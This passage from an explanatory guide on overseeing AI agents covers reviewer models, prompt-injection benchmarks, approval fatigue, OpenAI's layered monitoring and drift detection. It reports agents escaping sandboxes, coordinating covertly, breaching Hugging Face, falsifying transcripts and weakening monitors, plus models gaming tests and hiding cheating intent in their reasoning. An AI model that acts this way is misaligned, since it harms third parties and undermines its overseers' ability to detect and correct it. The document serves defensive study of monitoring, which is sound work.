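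Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. This is little evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Its recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections that run external code, reveal secrets or upload data. Recall on prompt injections drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of these misses were not serious.

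Anthropic published further tests when it made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. One was a pilot in which the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic had never had access to, so the gain probably extends beyond the examples it had studied.

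Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 synthetic prompt injections, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference mostly reflects the underlying models. Without the reviewers, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so auto mode had far fewer attacks left to stop than Auto-review did. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

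Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, found a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing people down, but the figure alone doesn't show that the reviewer stopped anything dangerous. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless tool calls would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

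### Independent tests

Tests by other researchers have produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test by Ji and colleagues, who wrote 128 synthetic scenarios about routine technical work, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services. They varied how specific the request was, how much an action could affect, and how risky the environment was.

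BestHub reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions (81.0%) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. A Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, which helps explain why the miss rate was so much higher than Anthropic's figure of 17%.

Auto mode also misses actions because it lets an agent edit files inside its project without consulting the reviewer. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer, so a better reviewer model would not have caught them. Among the actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3%.

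Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two synthetic benchmarks. SABER contains 682 coding tasks in which careless work causes harm. The other benchmark, which they built themselves, has 102 tasks that hide the harm inside a tool the user asks the agent to run, and a harmless twin of each task with the same request and command. The table gives their results for one trained classifier, one model with a written policy, auto mode and Caper:

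| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard scored 0.0% in the last column because it blocked nothing on that benchmark. TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of their harmless counterparts, so its blocking did not distinguish between them.

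Caper's developers also designed the hidden-harm benchmark, which suits Caper. They ran auto mode with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic ships. Another comparison is more persuasive because it kept the reviewer model the same. Without a report of the command's effects, the reviewer let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. A weaker reviewer also blocked far fewer harmless twins when it had the report, but it let slightly more harm through, so good evidence doesn't make up for a poor model.

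*Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by putting instructions for various tool calls where the agent would read them and recording auto mode's verdicts. When the same instructions were in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call. A reviewer that judges actions by the user's wishes gives little protection if the user asks for something harmful, or if somebody else can write in the user's name.

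A reviewer model's verdict on the same case may also change between runs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that only 8 of 40 simulated attacks were caught by Anthropic's internal monitor in all ten trials. A company that tests its reviewer only once on each case may therefore get a misleading result.

### Delay and cost

Caper's reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and 6.4 seconds or less in 95% of cases. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. Reviews cost $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same reviewer without the report of effects. Check Point claims its checks take less than 50 milliseconds, according to Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane* (2026), but the announcement describes no test behind that figure.

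A customer who has waited a day for a refund will not notice a review that takes about three seconds, but a coding agent that needs 300 reviews in a session would spend 16 minutes waiting for them. That delay is a good reason to reserve the reviewer for actions that could do damage. Auto mode's first stage also reduces the wait, because the model reasons at length only about actions it has already flagged. Anthropic says the reviewer uses few extra tokens per call, and the company no longer charges subscribers for them.

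### Steering instead of blocking

A refusal can end the task or lead the agent to look for another way to finish it. When auto mode refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's refusals.

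Check Point, which sells this kind of control as "agentic steering", tested it in its own laboratory, not on a commercial product. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions outright, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security controls. ETN gives no figures for these results. Check Point still recommends stopping an agent at once if an attacker has taken control of it.

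*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University and the University at Buffalo, describes a system that tracks how data moves while an agent runs and checks each flow against written policies. When a flow breaks a policy, the system gives the agent feedback on that violation to point it towards a safe alternative. In the researchers' own tests on the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. Fixed policies detected the violations, so the result doesn't measure a reviewer model's accuracy.

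*ClawSentry* (2026) compared feedback with blocking when the danger came from a malicious add-on package. Attacks succeeded slightly less often with blocking (8.47%) than with feedback (10.53%), and the agent completed a slightly higher share of its tasks. The test had only 60 cases, so each difference amounts to about one case. Even so, there is little to gain from giving feedback on a package that an attacker wrote, and blocking it keeps its instructions away from the agent.

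The vendor Airlock Digital claims in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) that simply blocking an agent's action can escalate risky behaviour. Its product returns an administrator's explanation or suggested alternative to the agent. The claim fits OpenAI's experience with persistent models, but an explanation carries the same risk as Progent's refusal messages. OpenAI watches for attempts to game Auto-review and stops the agent after repeated refusals.

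For the shop, a useful refusal would be "Ask the customer for a photo of the tear." The agent can act on that without learning how the reviewer scores claims.

### What people approve

Human approval also has a recall and a false positive rate, and both depend on what the person sees. In Claude Code's manual mode, the person often sees only a single command. If that command is `make clean`, they have the same problem as Caper's reviewer without its report.

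Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. Most of these commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they review some requests much more carefully than others.

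Anthropic measured attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they review more requests.

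The commands were synthetic and the testers had no work of their own to lose, so a developer with access to a live database might be more careful. The low stakes do not explain the decline over a session as easily, since they were the same throughout. Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product. The result for auto mode covers only obviously dangerous commands, whereas auto mode's earlier misses usually involved subtle questions of consent.

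Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who work on riskier systems may prefer manual approval, so the difference is weak evidence that auto mode prevented harm.

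Fatigue also leads people to turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks disabled. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

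When a reviewer model replaces approval prompts, users may not know that a check exists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed systems that compare an agent's actions with the user's original request and found that most do so invisibly. It suggests that users who never saw a prompt may struggle to make sense of a refusal, though nobody has tested this.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

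The gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates suggests that agents should ask for approval of plans more often and of single steps less often. A person can judge whether a plan matches the goal, and approving it covers many routine actions. Steps that are hard to undo still need their own approval prompt, since an agent may depart from the plan. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

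*Hedwig* (2026) adjusts the number of approval prompts to each user. In a simulated test with an invented user who had approved 95% of requests, the system skipped approval for low-risk plans. It still required approval for changes to security-sensitive files, regardless of the user's record. That exception is essential because Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts on average, and a system that treated this as informed consent would reduce checks on users who approve out of fatigue.

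Auto mode does not allow quick approval of some actions. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, but a project's own files cannot switch it on, so downloading someone else's code does not change who approves the agent's actions.

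At the shop, the manager should get prompts for refunds above $200, for accounts over the daily limit and for claims that the reviewer finds doubtful. If a prompt says only "Refund $340?", the manager may approve it by reflex. A better prompt shows the photo, the order, the customer's earlier refunds and the reason for the referral, and makes "ask for more information" as easy to choose as "approve". The shop can check the manager's attention by occasionally adding a test claim that ought to fail, as Anthropic did with its testers.

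### Shared blind spots

The main objection to reviewer models is that they may make the same mistakes as the agents they review. Auto mode uses one Claude model to review another, and Codex uses a second Codex agent. Trębacz (2025) said in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer were part of the same model. If an agent and its reviewer share a model that misinterprets a company's returns policy, the agent may propose the wrong refund and the reviewer may approve it.

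Models may also be lenient towards work that resembles their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its method, because it used Claude models to grade code reviews by Claude models. A reviewer can also give less protection against attackers who adapt to it than it did in tests on fixed sets of cases.

Giving the reviewer different information reduces the overlap, even if the models are the same. Auto mode's reviewer never reads the agent's justification, and Caper's reviewer has seen what the command does. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect Auto-review to become a guarantee, and they warn that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. They recommend other monitoring for that risk and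 keep the sandbox in place.

Both companies defend reviewers as one layer among several, and the argument holds as long as the other layers don't depend on the reviewer's judgement. The shop's spending limits and refund-only key meet that condition. If a fraudster convinces both the agent and the reviewer, the policy engine will still limit payments to that account to $500 a day until a manager approves more.

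## Continuous monitoring of running agents

If a fraudster convinces both the refund agent and its reviewer, the shop may discover the fraud only later, for example when it finds that six customers who requested refunds for torn coats share one address. A monitor searches records of agents' actions for such patterns, usually after the actions have run.

### What to record

Engineers call the records that a monitor reads telemetry. For agents there are five main kinds:

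| Record | What it can reveal at the shop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | The agent refunded $190 and the payment went through | Why the agent did it |
| Reasoning text | The agent doubted the photo but decided to pay | Anything the model did not write down |
| Network logs | The agent's computer contacted an unknown server | The purpose of the contact |
| System logs | A program opened the folder that holds the payment key | The instruction that led to it |
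| Identities | Which agent or subagent acted, and who started it | Whether it was right to act |

The harness normally records tool calls and reasoning text, which together make up the agent's transcript. Network and system logs come from other software, so staff can use them to check the transcript. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and found that agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), none of the attempts the company observed changed the logs its monitors read.

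Shared logins make it harder to tell agents apart. If both of the shop's agents log in to the order database as "refunds", the database's log shows one user. OpenAI's research agents shared a login for an internal service that supplied software packages, until the company removed it from new work in July 2026. An agent may also start subagents to do parts of its task. Each subagent needs its own identity and a link to the agent that started it, or staff cannot trace a bad refund back to the original request.

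### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and intended them to work separately. It switched off safeguards that it uses in its products so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. But all the sandboxes could use the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, starting two months before the break-in, agents misused this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

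| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI detected |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security tool flagged network scanning |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | An alert led responders to the compromised service, which they rebuilt |
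| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Nothing until 19 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster | A security tool flagged unusual calls involving accounts and permissions on 19 July |

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board in July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

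Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

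OpenAI had better evidence in its own records, because the agents' reasoning text often described the attack in plain English. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution to its task. Others identified it as hacking and refused to join.

OpenAI already had monitors that read this kind of text, and they covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. The company had not turned them on for these evaluations, so the failure in July was one of coverage.

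Better coverage alone might not have stopped the attack, because staff did not act fully on the alerts they received. On 27 June, responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run and discovered that its agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When responders dealt with the larger compromise on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know the message board's significance, and testing resumed two days later. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

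The records also let investigators examine the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents searching online for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the hidden strings but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, a belief that network logs alone could not have revealed. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

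To work this out, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of credits for AI models to analyse them. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say the report discloses any removals that were important to their conclusions.

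### OpenAI's four layers

A company that wants to monitor agents continuously cannot put that much effort into every transcript. OpenAI's earlier monitor saved effort by reviewing coding sessions only after they had ended, as Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The expanded system, which OpenAI described on 29 October 2026, instead runs lightweight checks on a large amount of traffic and examines suspicious cases more closely. Accounts by NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe four layers, numbered from 0 to 3.

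Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A language model computes numbers, called activations, as it produces each piece of text. A probe is a small classifier that checks these numbers for patterns associated with concerning behaviour. OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much of this behaviour as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.

OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer. If the probes leave 100,000 pieces of traffic unflagged and the later layers find three real problems in the 5,000 sampled pieces, the best estimate is that the probes missed 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 problems. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. The sample helps OpenAI measure how much the probes miss but adds little protection, because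 each missed problem has a 95% chance of not reaching the next layer.

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. One is frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding success at tasks. The other is employees' use of Codex. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter.

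Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. Harm can still occur in that time. If the shop's agent paid nine improper refunds at even intervals over an hour, about half the money would be gone before the first check.

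Layer 2 is an investigating agent that receives the cases the reviewer flags. It can read the monitored agent's full available history, including parts that no longer fit in the context window, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses two versions. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

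Layer 3 compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, system records and earlier incidents. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal Codex use. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. For work that skips Layer 3, it decides at Layer 2. At the shop, a similar check would compare the refunds in the agent's transcript with the payment provider's records. If the transcript showed one refund but the provider had paid two, someone should investigate.

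Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot with the type of work. The estimate dates from August, so it may not match the October system exactly.

OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The company's description gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot work out the system's recall or compare it with other monitors.

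Most companies could not copy the whole system, because activation probes need access to a model's internal computations, which companies do not get when they use a model through a provider's API. The shop could still have a second model read the agent's transcripts every half hour and compare them with its payment and network records.

### The replay

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with the new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had claimed that the monitors it had then would have given more than a day's warning.

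According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, three days before the breach. The replay probably counts from a later escape on the night of 9 July, which fits the 30-hour figure better. Either way, the warning would have come long before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI ran the replay on a case it already knew in detail, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The company had also used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' recall for the same types of behaviour. The good result is therefore weak evidence about how the system would handle an unfamiliar case, but it shows that the July records contained enough evidence for an early alert.

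The replay also cannot show how people would have reacted. OpenAI believes that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, but in June responders received an alert, found the message board and let the run continue. Real use provides better evidence, because in September the system detected a model that had reached the internet from an isolated training environment.

### How much the monitors see

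METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a separate review from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, which leaves 6% to 25% outside the system's scope.

The reviewers found that about 10% of eligible Codex traffic, meaning traffic the system is supposed to review, may have gone unreviewed between May and July because the system did not check one type of event. If the same gap applied to all eligible traffic, the monitors would have reviewed only about 68% to 85% of total traffic. The share of harmful actions caught would be lower still, because a monitor can review a harmful action without flagging it.

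The reviewers also found ways agents could, in principle, have delayed monitoring or kept hundreds of recent actions from it. OpenAI first said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. Diario TI reports that METR's summary was corrected on 29 October, and that OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

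The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation in the review sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a summary that the company could redact. The reviewers assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, so their coverage estimate does not describe the October version.

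OpenAI says it has since widened its coverage and now monitors all reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic. It also says it monitors most work by other models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI added that the system covers every internal deployment in which frontier models use tools. The earlier review is a good reason to have outsiders check these claims.

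A company can check for gaps in its monitoring by comparing the monitor's records with those of another system. The shop could take the payment provider's list of refunds and look for each one in the monitor's records. The refunds its second agent paid through the older system would be missing. The monitor's own dashboard would not show this gap, because it counts only the traffic that reaches the monitor.

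Coverage can also shrink while agents are working. OpenAI has disclosed several cases in which agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI is changing how it enforces monitoring on work that agents launch. OpenAI also plans to require a "monitoring safety case", a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for each category of work. Software would automatically stop work that falls short.

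Stopping unmonitored work automatically is a stronger protection than OpenAI's new instructions to Auto-review, because it doesn't rely on a model recognising each attempt. The simplest precaution is to deny agents permission to change their own monitors or alert settings.

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. The agents may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. The company plans to run pairs of similar tests to distinguish these possibilities. It also plans to let agents continue many times from the same point and to examine their activations.

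Monitoring internal work also gives a limited picture of how agents behave elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the results reflect how its researchers work and may not apply to other settings. For example, a refund agent that reads strangers' emails faces different problems from a coding agent in a research laboratory. Rare failures may also take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next.

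### Why readable reasoning matters

Most of OpenAI's system depends on models writing down their reasoning in a form that other models can understand. Without that reasoning, an action often looks innocent. For example, the refund agent makes the same tool call to look up an old order whether it is checking a customer's history or searching for an account number that it should not use.

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes 2025 research in which OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model during training. The monitor did best when it could read the model's full reasoning as well as its actions. In one case, the trained model found that a test checked only whether a function finished successfully, so it wrote a function that always returned "true".

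The researchers then penalised the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Penalising a model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor less useful without improving its behaviour.

For this reason, OpenAI does not change a model's reward when a training sample triggers one of its monitors, and it keeps the sample in the training data. This removes an incentive to hide misbehaviour, but the model may still be rewarded for misbehaving. OpenAI's technical report describes a case from before the July incident in which a model earned a positive reward for copying a hidden reference program. The company has to correct such problems in other ways, for example by repairing the task or adding graders that assess how an agent reached its answer.

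Developers can also penalise reasoning by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examines several such incidents (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for reasoning text). The evidence made the researchers less worried about these incidents, but they still expect enough training pressure on reasoning to make it less informative, and they aim to avoid grading it.

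The latest evidence on whether reasoning is becoming harder to monitor is mixed. In July, OpenAI's agents reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, concludes that Astra is hard to monitor and predicts that monitoring will be less effective as a result.

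The more control models have over their reasoning, the less reassuring it is when that reasoning shows no sign of misbehaviour, because a model that successfully hid its intentions would produce similar text. Greater control does not prove that models are using it this way. OpenAI now tests, during training and again before deployment, how well monitors can read a model's behaviour, so it may be able to detect a decline before it relies on the monitors for a new model.

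Activation probes and network logs offer partial protection because they do not depend on what a model writes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes as a practical safeguard that companies already use. But the systems it discusses monitor for misuse by people, and their developers did not test whether models could learn to evade the probes during training. Network logs are harder for a model to influence, but they reveal a problem only after the agent has tried to act.

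### The privacy cost

An agent's transcript contains everything the agent has read. At the shop, that includes customers' names, addresses, complaints and photos, and perhaps a health problem that a customer mentioned to explain a late return. If a monitor copies this into a log, the shop has a second collection of private data to protect. Transcripts may also contain passwords and keys, which makes them valuable to attackers.

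Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy. A monitor on an office agent reads whatever staff ask the agent to do, including drafts they never send and questions about their pay. It may also read messages from colleagues who never chose to use the agent.

OpenAI limits its monitoring of outside customers partly for this reason. According to Diario TI, the company monitors external tool use by models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Unlike the internal system, the external one does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation where the product supports this, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

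The external system also complies with agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of a customer's data. This can leave the monitor with less context, so these customers may get weaker protection against harm that develops over many steps. The system covers requests that include tools when developers send them through OpenAI's Responses API, but not through Chat Completions.

Companies may also want to reuse the records. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them to compare how the models behave. This makes tests more realistic, but removing names does not always make a detailed conversation anonymous. A customer who complains about a wedding dress with a particular stain, bought in a particular week, may be easy to recognise.

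Deleting records sooner reduces the privacy risk but makes investigations harder. OpenAI's agents left their first note for one another on 12 May, and the alert that exposed the behaviour came on 19 July. If the company had deleted all transcripts after 30 days, it could not have traced the behaviour to its start in training.

The shop could compromise by keeping different records for different periods. It might store each refund's amount, time, order number and agent identity for a year, and delete photos and full emails after 60 days unless an investigation needs them. The monitor could read the full text but save only its verdict and a short reason. Staff would need permission to open a full transcript, and the shop should log each time somebody does.

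## From alert to decision

If the refund agent pays nine refunds to one customer in an hour, the shop's monitor raises an alert. Someone then has to decide whether to stop the agent. The right choice depends on how often such alerts are correct and how much damage the agent can do in the meantime.

### How a monitor produces an alert

An anomaly alert needs a description of normal behaviour (the baseline), a measure of how far current behaviour is from it, and a threshold for raising the alarm. The simplest kind uses a fixed limit, such as an alert when the agent pays more than 60 refunds in a day. This rule is easy to understand, but a limit that works in June may be far too low in January, when customers return Christmas presents.

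A statistical detector calculates the limit from past records. If the agent issues an average of 40 refunds a day with a standard deviation of 6, a day with 61 refunds is (61 − 40) ÷ 6 = 3.5 standard deviations above the average. A shop with a threshold of 3 would get an alert.

Daily totals do not show changes in the mix of actions. Drift detectors therefore compare whole distributions, often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

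D = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Q(i) is the share of tool i in the baseline and P(i) is its share in recent activity. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they diverge.

| Tool call | Baseline | Ordinary week | Odd week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Reply to a customer | 30% | 31% | 25% |
| Issue a refund | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| Divergence from the baseline | 0 | 0.001 | 0.092 |

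A threshold of 0.05 would flag the unusual week, but the figure does not show whether the cause is fraud or a faulty batch of coats.

A learned model can detect patterns that nobody thought to measure. The shop could train one on past trajectories to predict the agent's next step and raise an alert when the agent does something very unlikely, such as paying a refund without looking up the order. Staff may find these alerts hard to interpret. If the training records contain undetected fraud, the model will learn to treat that fraud as normal.

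All of these methods work best when normal behaviour is stable, but an agent's normal behaviour often changes. A coding agent may get a kind of task it has never had before. A model update can change the refund agent's behaviour overnight, for example by making it look up every order twice. If the shop then builds a new baseline, it has little to compare the agent with during the first few days, when new faults are likely to appear. If the shop instead updates the baseline continuously, a slow change for the worse becomes part of it.

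SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* explains that narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones flag legitimate but unusual work until staff stop paying attention. It recommends comparing each agent's behaviour with a register of its expected tasks and tools. This baseline comes from what the agent is supposed to do, so a model update does not change it.

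### RiskGate: forecasting a breach

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a more ambitious system called RiskGate, which tries to predict when an agent will leave its safe range. It allows an action only if

S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε

S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on its record. U is the risk from drift, SB is the risk of systematic bias against a group of people, and RG is the risk that an innocent-looking action is part of a harmful sequence. The last term, ε, is a safety margin.

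RiskGate measures drift with the KL divergence, separately for tool calls and transaction outcomes, and converts each result into a distance from its threshold. If the shop's threshold were 0.12, the odd week's drift of 0.092 would give a distance of (0.12 − 0.092) ÷ 0.12 = 0.23. By default, RiskGate counts any distance of 0.3 or less as close to the threshold, so the shop would get a warning before the agent crossed it.

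The system then combines the distances for drift, bias and stability into a viability index, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and extends the line to zero. If the index is 0.6 and falling by 0.02 per evaluation, the system forecasts that it will reach zero after 30 more evaluations. As the agent deteriorates, RiskGate can tighten its thresholds but never loosen them, and it can use a kill switch as a last resort.

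The forecast tends to be late, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative. The index is an average, so it can stay positive after the agent has broken one of the limits. For example, if the distances are −0.2 for drift and 0.9 for the other two, the index is still 0.35. RiskGate also checks each limit separately, which solves much of this problem.

The 50-value window may cause a further delay. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which deterioration began at a median of 73 interactions. Soon after deterioration begins, most of the 50 values still come from the healthy period, so the fitted line understates the decline.

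The RiskGate paper matches the system's components to published agent failures and works through two attack scenarios mathematically, but it doesn't measure recall or false positive rate. In one scenario, an attacker splits a large sum into small transfers. The viability index stays well inside the safe range, and a separate component that checks sequences blocks the final transfer. This is a reason to combine drift detection with rules about sequences, but it doesn't show how either would perform on real traffic.

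### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 9 of the harmful actions and about 500 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 1.8% of these roughly 509 alerts are real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 85 staff hours a day.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless actions. Few monitors are likely to achieve that without missing many more harmful actions. A second stage is usually easier. Suppose a reviewer model examines the 509 flagged actions, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones:

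| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 8.1 on average |
| Harmless actions flagged | 500 | 25 |
| Total alerts | 509 | 33 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 24% |
| Staff time per day | 85 hours | 5.5 hours |

One person can now handle the alerts, but overall recall has fallen from 90% to 81%. Claude Code's auto mode involves the same kind of trade-off.

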